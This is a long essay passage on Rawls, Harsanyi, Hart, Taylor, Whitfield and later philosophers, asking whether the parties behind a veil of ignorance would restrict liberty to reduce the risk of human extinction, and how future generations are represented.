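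If Moehler and Weithman are right, whether the parties should know the probability of extinction is partly a moral question. The usual reason for hiding facts from the parties is that they might favour themselves. Knowing the risk of extinction would not help them do so, because extinction would kill everyone, whatever their class or religion. But a high risk from advanced technology might suggest to them which generation they belonged to, which Rawls also wanted to hide.

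### Scoring the charters

With Harsanyi's rule the parties can compare the two charters directly. The expected utility of the safety-first charter, counting restricted survival, tyranny and extinction in that order, is:

0.88 × 80 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 71.4

The liberty-first charter has an expected utility of 100 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of extinction under that charter. If *p* is 10%, it scores 90 and the parties should choose it. If *p* is 30%, it scores 70 and they should choose the safety-first charter. The two charters have equal expected utility when *p* is about 28.6%.

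The assumed values imply keeping every liberty at a 25% risk of extinction, which may seem reckless. Harsanyi uses the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, in which such numbers describe the gambles a person would accept. If free survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, someone who values restricted survival at 80 is indifferent between living with restricted liberties for certain and taking an 80% chance of living in freedom with a 20% chance that humanity dies out. Many people would find that gamble appalling. If they would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction to escape the restrictions, they value restricted survival at 99.

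Rawls objected that such numbers only measure people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi answered that they measure how much people care about things. For example, someone may pay $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 because they need the $1,000 very badly. The table shows how much the result depends on the values and probabilities the parties use.

| Change to the example | Score of the safety-first charter | *p* at which the charters are equal |
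|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4 | 28.6% |
| Restricted survival is worth 99 instead of 80 | 88.1 | 11.9% |
| Tyranny is worth −100 instead of 10 | 60.4 | 39.6% |
| The chance of tyranny is 30% instead of 10%, and that of restricted survival 68% | 57.4 | 42.6% |
| Extinction is worth −1,000 instead of 0 | 51.4 | 4.4% |

The last row might appeal to someone who also counts the loss of all the people who would have lived later. Under every set of assumptions in the table, liberty is the better choice if the risk is low enough, and safety is better if it is high enough. So for Harsanyi, neither liberty nor survival has absolute priority, and the parties have to estimate probabilities and values as well as they can.

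The parties need evidence about the actual dangers to estimate *p*, because the principle of insufficient reason gives different answers depending on how they list the outcomes. The liberty-first charter has two possible outcomes in the example, so treating them as equally likely would make *p* 50%. If the parties listed extinction by AI, by nuclear war and by pandemic as separate outcomes, *p* would rise to 75%, even though the dangers were the same. If they have very little evidence, they can still work backwards from their choice, as in the election example. Parties who choose the liberty-first charter act as if *p* were no higher than 28.6%, and they can ask whether they believe that.

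Harsanyi made the same kind of judgement about civil liberties. He thought that poor countries often had to concentrate power in the government, and perhaps curtail some civil liberties, to start economic growth. He asked what entitled a philosopher to tell them that no amount of development could justify even the smallest restriction. This is a little unfair to Rawls, who did not apply the strict priority of liberty to societies too poor to make liberty effective. But that exception would not cover a rich democracy facing extinction, and Harsanyi's question is much harder to answer there. Harsanyi did not discuss such a case, but he expected technology to create harder moral problems, and one of his examples was "robots and computers truly competitive with humans".

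A follower of Rawls could refuse to put catastrophes on the same scale as ordinary losses. Harsanyi's theory includes an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth taking to get a good outcome instead of a middling one. Daskal argues that this axiom is central to the dispute, and that Rawls's most natural reply to Harsanyi is to reject it. The parties' first aim would then be to avoid outcomes below a certain line. They would compare outcomes above the line only if the charters gave them the same chance of staying above it.

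The choice between the charters would then depend on where the line was:

- **Only extinction is below the line.** The safety-first charter has a 98% chance of staying above it, so the liberty-first charter is better only if *p* is less than 2%.
- **Extinction and permanent tyranny are below the line.** The safety-first charter has an 88% chance of staying above it, so the liberty-first charter is better if *p* is less than 12%.
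- **Any restriction of basic liberties is below the line.** The safety-first charter has no chance of staying above it, and the liberty-first charter is better unless extinction is certain.

The last of these is closest to the priority of liberty, but it groups a temporary curfew with the end of humanity. Daskal doubts that people value things this way. Someone with a headache will not take a pill that seriously threatens their career, but taking it makes sense once the threat is small enough. He concludes that rejecting continuity does not save the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberty.

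### Experiments behind a veil

The political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) ran experiments to find out what people choose when they do not know their own position. In *Choosing Justice*, they thought that Rawls and Harsanyi had failed to agree because each was reasoning alone, and one person cannot reproduce the exchange of views in a varied group. They asked small groups to discuss how a society should distribute income, and looked for unanimous agreement. The participants did not know what share of the income they would get. Colleagues in Poland repeated the initial experiments.

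The groups usually agreed, and most chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing that nobody fell below a certain floor, rather than adopt Rawls's principle or Harsanyi's. Suppose one policy gives a lowest income of $15,000 and an average of $30,000, a second gives $12,000 and $40,000, and a third gives $4,000 and $45,000. Someone who cares only about the worst-off would choose the first, someone who cares only about the average would choose the third, and a group that sets a floor of $10,000 would choose the second. People in these experiments wanted protection from poverty, but above the floor they would let the poorest have a little less so that others could have a lot more.

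Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI assistant, and their choices affected what they earned. Compared with participants who knew their position in a group, those behind the veil more often chose a principle that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often stood by this choice on reflection. The difference came from greater concern with fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk. This fits Moehler's reading better than the idea that people behind a veil favour the worst-off because they are afraid of being among them. The studies show that the veil moves some people towards helping those with least, but not that these people follow maximin.

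Neither set of experiments can show what people would choose if extinction were possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups divided income, and the AI assistant in the later studies helped people with harvesting. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that results might change with other uses of AI. The participants also had no liberties to give up. In both cases a bad result meant that some people got less than others, but everyone was still alive to receive something. The most popular principle in the income experiments depends on a guaranteed floor, and neither of the two charters guarantees one. A researcher could ask people to imagine the end of humanity, but could not give their choices real consequences the way a payment does for choices about income.

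## 1973 to 2014: Hart's objection and the later defences of the priority of liberty

Harsanyi and Arrow objected that maximin leads people to make bad choices. In his 1973 article *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority*, H. L. A. Hart objected that maximin doesn't settle whether liberty should come first. The parties are supposed to avoid the worst outcome, but they must already know which of two bad outcomes is worse. Rawls accepted much of this criticism, and from 1981 he based the priority of liberty mainly on an ideal of the citizen. Extinction did not come up in this debate, but the parties face the same problem when they have to compare extinction with tyranny.

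### Hart's comparison

Hart imagines people who would give up some of their political rights to an authoritarian government because they have good reason to think this would make them much richer. The priority of liberty forbids this exchange even if everyone wants it. To find out whether the parties would accept such a rule, Hart asks who would be worst off with and without it.

If a society has no priority rule and trades political liberty for wealth, the worst-off person is someone who longs to take part in politics and cares nothing for the extra money. Under a priority rule, the worst-off person is one of the poorest people in a society only just rich enough for the rule to apply. They would gladly give up the vote for a higher income, but the rule does not allow it.

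Maximin supports the priority of liberty only if losing the vote is worse than being poor and unable to trade the vote away. Hart thinks the parties cannot tell whether it is, because the veil hides how strong their various desires are. Once the veil lifts, some people will prefer to be poor with a vote, and others to be comfortable without one. According to Pomona College's notes on the article, the parties therefore cannot use maximin to decide which charter to choose. Better information about probabilities would not help them, because they are also unsure what they care about.

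Hart saw the same difficulty when two liberties conflict. Some people want more freedom for the press and others want more privacy, and the parties cannot know which they will want. He was less sceptical about religious freedom. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he allowed that anyone who understands what it is to have a faith might agree that a believer would suffer more from a ban on practising it than a poor person with little use for religious liberty would suffer from missing a large gain in wealth.

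Rawls presented the priority of liberty as a choice that rational people would make in their own interest, but Hart suspected that he was relying on an ideal he had not stated. The choice makes most sense for a public-spirited citizen who counts political activity and service to others among the chief goods of life and would never give them up for money. Such a citizen may be admirable, but self-interest does not require everyone to be one.

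### Ranking tyranny and extinction

The two charters raise the same problem. Suppose for the moment that precautions never fail, so the safety-first charter carries no risk of extinction and its worst outcome is permanent tyranny. The worst outcome of the liberty-first charter is still extinction, which has a value of 0 in the example.

| Assumed value of permanent tyranny | Worst outcome of the liberty-first charter | Worst outcome of the safety-first charter | Charter that maximin favours |
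|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Extinction (0) | Tyranny (10) | Safety-first |
| −20 | Extinction (0) | Tyranny (−20) | Liberty-first |

The parties would switch charters even if the value of tyranny fell only from 1 to −1, because maximin depends on the order of the outcomes, not the distance between them. Harsanyi's rule is much less sensitive to such changes. With the original probabilities, lowering the value of tyranny from 10 to −20 raises the extinction risk at which the two charters are equal from 28.6% to 31.6%.

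If precautions can fail, maximin never favours the safety-first charter in this example. The charters still tie if tyranny is better than extinction, and the liberty-first charter wins if tyranny is worse. The liberty-first charter can win only because the example assumes that it cannot lead to tyranny. If either charter could lead to either catastrophe, their worst outcomes would be the same however the parties ranked the two catastrophes.

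Rawls drew up his list of primary goods to compare citizens with one another, not to compare a bad life with no life. Applied to extinction, the list seems to rank it last, since the dead have no liberties, income or self-respect, and nobody living under a tyranny could have less than that. But Rawls also thought that without self-respect nothing may seem worth doing, so a tyranny that permanently destroyed self-respect might leave its subjects with very little. Still, many people have lived under cruel governments and wanted to go on living. Some may have done so because they hoped the government would fall, and a permanent tyranny takes away that hope. A party behind the veil doesn't know whether they would want to go on living under such a government, just as Hart's parties don't know how much they would miss the vote.

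### An ideal of the citizen

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, Rawls (1981) admitted that Hart had found two serious gaps in his theory. Rawls had not properly explained why the parties would put the basic liberties first, and he had given no satisfactory way of adjusting the liberties to one another when they conflict. He published a longer version of the lecture the following year.

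Rawls now bases the priority of liberty on a conception of citizens as free and equal people who have the two moral powers. He calls this conception liberal, and says that his case rests on it and not, as Hart had thought, on rational interests alone. He openly adopts an ideal, though not quite the one Hart had attributed to him, since Rawls's citizens need not enjoy politics. He accepts that in a large modern society most people may care less about voting than about freedom of thought and conscience, and that political liberties may matter mainly because they protect the other liberties. He thinks this protective role is enough to give the political liberties priority.

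Some of his reasons concern the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good. People's present way of life may not be the best one for them, so they need the freedom to reconsider it, including the freedom to make mistakes. Many also want to understand why their beliefs are true and their aims worthwhile, rather than simply adopt them from others.

Other reasons concern the sense of justice. Everyone benefits from living among people they can trust to act justly. Rawls observes that this trust develops slowly and is easier to destroy than to build. A society without it would need a severe and expensive system of punishment, which would itself endanger liberty. He also extends his earlier argument from self-respect. When citizens publicly guarantee one another's liberties, they show that they regard one another as trustworthy and recognise the value each attaches to their own way of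 life.

Rawls's last reason is that a free society lets people share in achievements they could not manage alone. He compares it to an orchestra whose members could each have learned any instrument. No one has time to master them all, so each player learns one, and together they do what any of them might have done in a longer life.

The grounds Rawls later gave for the priority of liberty are also reasons to avoid extinction. People must be alive to revise their aims, trust their neighbours or play in an orchestra. If liberty matters because it lets people develop and use their moral powers, survival matters even more for the same reason, since some people manage to think for themselves under an oppressive government but death ends that ability for everyone. Rawls's later grounds therefore explain why citizens should not trade their liberties for money much better than they explain why citizens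 should not restrict those liberties to survive.

Rawls might not have regarded this as a failure. He says that an argument from the original position always depends on the list of principles the parties choose from, and that he is only trying to show that they would prefer his principles to the traditional alternatives: utilitarianism, perfectionism (which tells society to promote human excellence) and intuitionism (which weighs competing values without a fixed ranking). None of these is the safety-first charter, which protects liberty absolutely except where extinction is at stake. So Rawls could be right that the parties would reject all three, even if they would choose the safety-first charter over the liberty-first one.

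He does say that the basic liberties have "absolute weight" against considerations of the public good. A government may not take the vote away from a group to stop its members from blocking policies needed for economic growth. Even in wartime, it may not draft only certain groups on the grounds that this would cause the least social disruption. But by the public good Rawls means what utilitarians try to maximise, such as the satisfaction of people's preferences, and it is unclear whether this includes the survival of all citizens. He objects to that kind of draft because it discriminates. In *A Theory of Justice* he had accepted conscription where the defence of liberty itself requires it, although conscription severely restricts the freedom of those who have to serve.

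### Regulating liberty and restricting it

Rawls's answer to the problem of conflicting liberties removes some of the tension between liberty and safety. He distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. Rules about who speaks when in a meeting regulate speech without restricting it, because nobody can be heard if everyone talks at once. A ban on arguing for a religious or political doctrine restricts speech, and so does a ban on discussing facts that people need to judge whether their society is just. The law must protect what Rawls calls the "central range of application" of each liberty. He also dropped the requirement that the system of liberties be as extensive as possible, and asked instead for a "fully adequate" one.

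This scheme might permit a law against publishing instructions for making a lethal virus, because such instructions do little to help anyone judge the government or decide how to live. It would not permit a law against criticising the government's biosecurity policy. The liberty-first charter could therefore allow more precautions than its name suggests, and the two charters would differ only over precautions that restrict liberties within their central range, such as cancelling elections or banning opposition parties.

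### A smaller part for maximin

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, keeps maximin only as a way of organising the parties' thoughts, because asking about the worst outcomes makes them consider which interests are fundamental. Of the three conditions for using it, the parties' ignorance of probabilities now plays a relatively minor part. Most of the argument depends on the other two, which are that his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum and that the alternatives could lead to intolerable outcomes.

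Rawls no longer needs the example of slavery to make the second claim. A majority might benefit from limiting the political rights and religious freedom of a small, weak minority, and the principle of average utility might then support doing so. He thinks the parties must regard this as unacceptable, because they act as trustees for citizens and should not gamble with those citizens' basic rights when they have a satisfactory alternative.

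His guaranteed minimum is the position of the least advantaged people in a just society. He denies that it is a natural level, independent of society, below which a person's utility drops steeply towards minus infinity. Yet extinction looks very much like a fall below such a level. Rawls's principles can guarantee everyone a decent position only if the society survives.

Rawls acknowledges that in some situations people cannot avoid putting their basic freedoms in jeopardy. He says the original position is not one of them, because the parties can choose his two principles. This is reasonable if the danger comes from utilitarianism, which the parties can reject, but they cannot prevent a pandemic by choosing principles. If keeping every liberty could lead to extinction and restricting some could lead to tyranny, people's freedoms are in jeopardy whichever charter the parties choose, and Rawls's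 argument no longer applies in the form he gave it.

### Promises people can keep

Rawls continued to rely on the strains of commitment, the difficulty of keeping an agreement that turns out badly. In *Justice as Fairness* he explains them by distinguishing a choice from an agreement. Someone who makes a risky choice can intend from the start to get out of it if things go wrong, but someone who makes an agreement in good faith has to expect to keep it. So people can rationally choose some things that they cannot honestly agree to. The parties are agreeing on principles permanently, and a citizen who ends up badly off cannot plead ignorance or surprise, because the parties knew what might happen.

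People can fail to keep such an agreement without rebelling against it. Rawls also worries about citizens who become withdrawn and cynical, obeying the law but no longer regarding its principles as their own. A permanent tyranny would probably produce both rebels and cynics, which is a strong reason not to accept a charter that could lead to one.

The liberty-first charter can produce severe strains too. Suppose the police learn that someone is about to release a virus that could kill everyone. The virus is in one of a thousand houses, and the police can find it in time only by searching them all without warrants. If the charter forbids this, everyone must keep the agreement even though they may all die. Most people would surely break it, and they could hardly have promised in good faith to follow a rule they knew they would abandon in such a case.

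So neither charter clearly passes the test. Rawls says in a footnote that if the parties could not accept any of their options in good faith, the original position would not be "well posed". That seems true of a choice between a charter with no exceptions and one that permits whatever an emergency seems to require. The parties would need a third charter, with exceptions narrow enough for people to live with.

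### Great importance and absolute priority

Taylor calls it the "Inference Fallacy" to conclude that liberty must have lexical priority because it protects something very important. Some people care about their health more than anything they could buy, but will still accept a slight risk of illness to go on holiday, and Taylor thinks Rawls overlooks this kind of possibility. Rawls makes the inference in his arguments from self-respect and from stability. A stable society is valuable, but a small restriction on liberty need not make a society unstable. Fining people who advocate violent revolution might even make it more stable.

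Taylor accepts that the strains of commitment justify lexical priority for some liberties. A believer who fears damnation may be unable to obey a law against worship. People would also find it very hard to accept a law that let the state take organs from living people without their consent. The case for freedom of speech is less clear, because stable democracies have quite different laws on libel, obscenity and incitement to racial hatred, and their citizens seem able to live with them. Taylor thinks Socrates and Galileo, who suffered for their philosophical beliefs, are famous partly because such people are rare.

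Taylor argues that to justify lexical priority for a liberty, one has to show that it is necessary for an interest that itself has lexical priority. He finds such an interest in Rawls's claim that free people care most about being able to choose and revise their own aims, which he connects with Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy. People are autonomous when they can step back from the desires that nature and society have given them and decide which to encourage and which to resist. Someone who gave up this ability for money would be giving up part of what makes them more than a creature of impulse. The ability depends on freedom of thought and speech and on some security of person and property, so no amount of money can justify restricting those. Taylor developed this reading at length in *Reconstructing Rawls* (2011), which its publisher describes as an attempt to reclaim Rawls for the Enlightenment.

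The repair creates a problem for Rawls, who later wanted principles that people with very different philosophies could all accept. Taylor doubts that a utilitarian could agree that controlling one's desires matters more than satisfying them. If he is right, the priority of liberty follows from one contested view of human life.

The repair also does little to rule out restrictions that prevent extinction. Taylor says that the basic liberties are valuable only as means to autonomy. If a very poor society could best promote autonomy by restricting them until it could afford schools and enough leisure for people to reflect on their lives, he thinks it should do so, and that refusing would "fetishize" them. He is thinking of poverty, as Rawls was when he came to allow a principle covering basic needs to precede the first principle. But Taylor's reasoning seems to apply equally well to a restriction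 that keeps people alive. People must be alive to choose their own aims, and if they would soon regain the liberty they had given up, Taylor's interest in autonomy would count in favour of the restriction.

Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, comes closer to the subject. He observes that a constant threat of violent death, such as from civil unrest or uncontrolled crime, would make it hard for anyone to form and revise a plan of life, even if the state compensated them in other ways. A danger of extinction would probably have the same effect if people felt it every day, but most do not. People went on planning careers and having children throughout the Cold War.

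In the same chapter Taylor distinguishes liberties that support autonomy directly from those that support it indirectly. Freedom of speech supports it directly, and he thinks nothing can compensate for banning a topic, because people then cannot think it through for themselves. Protection from arbitrary arrest supports it indirectly, by giving people a safe space in which to think. He allows some trade-offs with indirect liberties, since a small increase in the risk of wrongful arrest might leave people just as able to plan their lives if the state also spent more on the media. On this view a government could more easily justify searching laboratories than censoring scientific papers, even though a published recipe for a virus might be a much greater danger. A ban on such recipes would interfere so little with anyone's plan of life that Taylor's rule against banning topics seems too strict.

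Taylor has the most trouble with the right to vote. Suppose that before each election the government chose a tenth of the population at random and let only them vote. Politicians would still have to please a representative sample of citizens, so other liberties would probably be as safe as before, and the other nine-tenths would save the time it takes to vote. If the vote mattered only as protection for other liberties, it would be hard to object to this system. Taylor therefore suggests basing political liberty on the other moral power, the sense of justice, which people develop and express by helping to make laws. This could put political liberty above civil liberty, although Rawls gave them equal weight. It also comes close to the ideal of the public-spirited citizen that Hart had found implicit in Rawls's argument. Someone who shares that ideal has a strong reason not to sell the vote.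 They have much less reason to keep voting if it would lead to extinction, because nobody would be left to make laws or obey them.

### Whitfield's reply

Whitfield (2009), in *The Priority of Liberty*, argues that Rawls can support lexical priority without Kant, because the strains of commitment, which Taylor underestimates, are enough by themselves. The veil exists to keep facts such as the rarity of people like Socrates from influencing the choice. A party might turn out to be someone who would rather die than give up the freedom to think and speak. Since any party can veto a proposal, the parties cannot adopt principles that such a person could not honestly accept.

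He also questions whether a restriction can ever really be equal. A limit on public protest does no harm to an ascetic who has withdrawn from worldly affairs, but it may ruin a political activist's life. The government could pay the activist compensation, but the ascetic would then be poorer because of their beliefs, and money would again affect people's standing as citizens. Whitfield concludes that only lexical priority keeps citizens equal.

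A ban on large gatherings during an emergency applies to everyone, but it affects a churchgoer more than a hermit. So a temporary restriction may damage some people's self-respect even if the law treats everyone alike. Whether it does will depend partly on the reason for it. People can accept a heavier burden without feeling like inferior citizens if they can see that it is necessary and that others would carry it if their positions were reversed.

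The argument from vetoes is weaker, because it rules out too much. If a party might turn out to be Socrates, they might also turn out to be a parent who could never honestly accept a charter that forbade the only measure that would save their children. The parent's attitude is reasonable and far more common. If one such person is enough to block a charter, the parties must reject the liberty-first charter as well as the safety-first one. Socrates also chose death only for himself, whereas someone who preferred human extinction to a loss of liberty would be choosing for everyone, including people who would rather live.

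Whitfield accepts that lexical priority may not apply at the edges of a liberty. For example, the freedom to worship is part of the core of religious liberty, but officials' freedom to wear religious symbols at work is not. This makes his view more plausible, but it also concedes something to Taylor, who had asked why small restrictions should never be acceptable in return for large benefits. The remaining dispute is about where the core ends.

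To show that he need not rely on Kant, Whitfield argues that stability comes first, because people can exercise the moral powers only in a stable society that does not strain them excessively. By this reasoning survival would come even earlier, since a society must exist before it can be stable. But Whitfield follows Rawls in holding that the right kind of stability requires citizens to support their institutions because they think them just. A population that had survived under permanent tyranny would not meet this condition, even if it was orderly.

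### Emergency powers as a threat

A defender of liberty can give a better answer than any of these by accepting that the dead have no moral powers but arguing that the authority to suspend liberty is itself a standing danger to those powers. The parties decide whether every future government may suspend elections, including governments they would never trust, rather than whether to suspend them during a particular crisis.

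Rawls gives some support to this worry. The parties know that their society is rich and organised enough to be a democracy, but not whether its people want democracy. He points out that Germany between 1870 and 1945 had the wealth, technology and educated population for democracy, but lacked the political will. He adds that history contains more dictatorships, aristocracies and theocracies than democracies, though he does not think the parties could derive a probability from this. The parties would be rash to assume that officials who hold emergency powers will want to give them up, and AI could make it much harder to remove a government that kept them.

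A small danger can become serious if it lasts long enough. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a government uses its emergency powers to make itself permanent. The chance that this happens is about 9.5% over a century, close to the 10% in the example, and about 39% over five centuries. If new technology makes extinction likely only for the next fifty years, a charter that keeps the emergency powers for ever will keep adding to the risk of tyranny long after the reason for them has gone.

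The powers can also do harm when nobody uses them. Rawls thinks citizens trust one another more if the constitution settles their liberties once and for all, and he says these liberties should not depend on "conjectural calculations" about the balance of social interests. Under the safety-first charter, people would keep their liberties only while officials' estimates of the risk of extinction stayed fairly low, and those estimates are about as conjectural as any calculation a government makes.

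This answer gives the parties a good reason to fear the safety-first charter, but it does not restore lexical priority. It defends liberty as a protection against one catastrophe, so the parties have to compare the probability of that catastrophe with that of the other. Suppose they only want people to go on exercising their moral powers, and people can still do so under the restrictions. The liberty-first charter is then better only if *p* is below 12%, the same threshold as when the parties drew their line above both catastrophes. If the chance of tyranny were 39% instead of 10%, the safety-first charter would preserve the moral powers only 59% of the time, and the liberty-first charter would be better if *p* was below 41%.

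The parties could reduce the risk of permanent tyranny by making the powers expire. At one chance in a thousand each year, powers that lasted ten years would carry a risk of about 1%. An expiry date would help with a temporary threat, but much less with something like the knowledge of how to make a lethal virus, which people are unlikely to forget after ten years.

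## 1977 to 2025: whom the parties represent when humanity might end

The example of the two charters gives extinction a value of 0 without specifying whose loss this measures. The parties know that they exist, so they have strong reason to fear a catastrophe that could kill them. But if humanity ended because people stopped having children, it is not clear that the parties or anyone else would lose much. How far the parties should go to prevent extinction therefore depends on whom they represent. Philosophers have disputed that question since the 1970s, usually while discussing how much each generation should save for the next.

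### Dying early and never living

Suppose one virus kills everyone on Earth within a month, while another makes everyone infertile but does no other harm, so the last person dies of old age about a century later. Humanity ends either way, but only the deadly virus takes decades of life from billions of people. The infertile generation would still suffer, since many of its members would have wanted children, and the last of them would grow old with nobody to nurse them. These are losses to people who exist, whereas the people who would have lived later never come to exist, so they cannot miss anything.

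Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, ask who has been treated unjustly if no later people come to exist. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, says that extinction might be bad but could not be an injustice, because it would be unjust to nobody. There could still be other reasons to prevent extinction, since it might be a terrible loss of value even if it wronged no one. But each party in the original position looks after their own interests, so a loss that falls on nobody gives them no reason to act.

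The interests of people alive today may be enough to justify measures against existential risk. Barrett and Schmidt cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most such measures would be a high priority even if only those people counted. Justice may also require a society to maintain its population to some extent. In *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers*, Meijers (2017) asks whether there can be too few people from the point of view of justice, and argues that liberal egalitarian theories such as Rawls's support some limits on how a population may change.

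### One unknown generation

Rawls assumed that the parties all belong to one generation but do not know which. He thought an assembly of everyone who will ever live would "stretch fantasy too far". Hubin explains in *Justice and Future Generations* (1976) that Rawls wanted anyone to be able to enter the original position at any time, simply by reasoning under its restrictions.

Rawls himself noticed a difficulty with this set-up. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and the parties cannot change that. If the parties care only about themselves, they do best by consuming everything. They would also spend nothing to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen in their lifetimes.

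In 1971 Rawls solved the problem by treating the parties as heads of families who care about their children and grandchildren. Each generation looks after the next one or two, so concern extends into the distant future. His critics found this arbitrary. The philosopher Jane English, a former student of his, objected that it doesn't tell us how much the parties care. They might be willing to starve to send their children to college, or only to buy a cheaper car. Finneron-Burns asks why they should care about their descendants but not about their contemporaries. She also takes up Brian Barry's worry about "sleepers", policies that do no harm for several generations and then do a great deal. For example, a store of dangerous material that will leak in 300 years doesn't threaten the parties' grandchildren. Concern for descendants would not protect against infertility either, because a generation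 with no children has no descendants to care about.

Rawls thought that each generation should save enough to help establish just institutions, and that once these were secure, no further net saving was necessary. He wanted to avoid very heavy demands on people living now. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen mentions a model by Arrow in which treating all generations' welfare equally requires the present generation to save at least two-thirds of what it produces. Rawls asks for much less, but his principle concerns what people owe their successors and does not obviously require people to have successors.

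Rawls did not use maximin to decide how much each generation should save, and he put no other decision rule in its place. Suppose the first generation can live at a level of 10 and leave the next one at 10, or live at 8 and leave the next one at 40. The worst position is 10 without saving and 8 with it, so maximin forbids saving. Later people cannot compensate the first generation for its loss. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) point out in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that Rawls rejected maximin here because it would require no saving at all, which seems to concede that his conditions for using the rule do not hold between generations.

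People who accept restrictions mainly so that humanity will still exist in a thousand years are making a sacrifice for later generations, and Rawls had already given up maximin for such choices. The Rawlsian case for applying maximin to extinction is therefore stronger when the danger is to people already alive.

Rawls expected humanity to end some day. According to *Environmental Ethics*, he saw no injustice in the first generation having to save without inheriting anything, or in the last inheriting without having to save, because the sequence has to begin and end somewhere. That is reasonable if nobody can choose when it ends, but a charter that affects the risk of extinction gives people some influence over the date.

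### English's rule

English proposed a simpler solution in 1977, and Rawls adopted a version of it in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The parties choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They would inherit nothing if earlier generations had saved nothing, and they would have to pass on nearly all of a large inheritance if every generation had to save nearly everything, so they choose a principle between these extremes. The argument no longer has to assume that the parties feel any special affection for their descendants.

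The rule also gives the parties a reason to prevent catastrophes that would kill people centuries after the decision that caused them. A party might belong to the generation living beside a store of hazardous material when it leaks, and would want the people who built the store to have been more careful.

Knowing that they exist gives the parties much less reason to care how long humanity lasts. Suppose a charter lets each generation run a 10% risk of killing everyone alive in return for higher incomes. The chance that humanity survives ten such generations is only about 35%. But the parties know that humanity survived every earlier gamble, because they exist. They inherit the wealth from those gambles and have to fear only the one in their own lifetime. A party might well refuse a 10% risk of an early death, but no party represents the generations that would never exist if a gamble failed.

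It is also odd to ask the parties what they would want earlier generations to have done, because small changes in policy change who is born. Parfit observed that a person conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been somebody else. In Finneron-Burns's example, a man meets his wife at a wind-energy plant. If the country had kept investing in coal, he might have worked in a mine, married someone else and had different children. Mogensen notes that after a few generations, two policies might produce populations with no members in common.

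This leads to the non-identity problem. If a wasteful policy leaves people in the next century poor, but with lives still worth living, it has not made them worse off, because they would never have existed under a better policy. That makes it hard to explain how the policy harmed them. Porter and Gibbons offer their own answer. Some philosophers reply that people have duties to whoever lives in the future, without needing to know who that will be. Barrett and Schmidt find this plausible if there will be future people, but doubt that it can establish a duty to bring any into existence.

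Under English's rule, people who are glad to be alive might want earlier generations to have done whatever led to their birth. Many people born after 1962 would probably not exist if the Cuban missile crisis had never happened, but it would be absurd to conclude that the risks governments took that year were therefore just.

### People who might never exist

Another way to represent future generations is to include everyone who could exist, and to hide from the parties whether they ever will. Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit both discussed this idea, and R. M. Hare favoured it. Parfit pointed out that assuming one will exist whatever principle one chooses is like assuming one will be a man when choosing a principle that would harm women. But he did not think including possible people solved the problem. We can imagine never having existed, he argued, but we cannot suppose that this may actually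 turn out to be true of us. We therefore cannot ask what it would be rational to choose in case it is.

Finneron-Burns agrees that including possible people in the original position is incoherent, because "possible person" does not refer to anyone who could have wants or interests. Including them also seems to give people who will never live a say over those who will. She thinks this second objection is weaker, because a party who might exist has a reason to choose carefully even if they turn out not to exist.

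If the idea did make sense, the parties would have to compare living with never existing. Finneron-Burns reports Tim Mulgan's suggestion that they might go to either of two extremes. Any large population will probably include someone who suffers so much that their life is worse than never existing. If that life has a value of −5 and never existing has a value of 0, the worst outcome in any populated world is −5 and the worst outcome in an empty one is 0. Under maximin, the parties would therefore choose the empty world. Rawls recommended maximin for its caution, but when applied to possible people it favours extinction over a world in which nearly everyone flourishes.

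If no life is worse than not existing, the parties will want the best possible chance of existing. Suppose 1,000 parties can choose between a world with ten people at a welfare level of 90 and one with 1,000 people at a level of 1. Each party has a 1% chance of existing in the smaller world, for an expected value of 0.9, and is certain to exist in the larger one, for an expected value of 1. A party who maximises expected utility should therefore choose the larger world, even though its inhabitants have lives barely worth living. Finneron-Burns rejects both results, since most people think there should be some human beings in the future but not as many as possible.

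### Choosing as evidence

Gustafsson and Mogensen include only people who actually exist at some time, but they change how the parties think about their choice. In their Case One, the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and have descendants who live much better than it does. The parties choose a principle for this situation without knowing which generation they belong to.

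Despite the veil of ignorance, the parties can work out which generation they belong to. A later generation will exist only if they choose a principle that requires saving. Their own existence cannot depend on what they now choose, so they must belong to the first generation. Saving would only make them worse off, so they choose to consume everything and let humanity end with them. English's rule does not stop them, because there are no earlier generations whose behaviour they could regret.

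One might object that the veil should rule out any option that reveals so much. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that the veil is meant to hide facts that distinguish some people from others. If humanity ends with the first generation, belonging to it distinguishes nobody, since it contains everyone who ever lives. They also consider making the parties trustees, as Rawls sometimes did in his later work, but trustees could use the same reasoning to conclude that they must represent the first generation. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, thinks that a fuller account of how the parties reason can defend Rawls's later theory against the objection about the first generation.

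Gustafsson and Mogensen blame the assumption that the parties cause their society to have the principles they choose. In their version, the choice is only evidence of the principles their society already has. For this evidence to matter, the parties must follow evidential decision theory, under which people should choose whatever they would be most pleased to learn they were going to choose. Under its rival, causal decision theory, people should choose what they expect to cause the best result.

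Mogensen illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected you to leave the transparent one. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice cannot change their contents. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the opaque box, because people who do that nearly always find $1,000,000.

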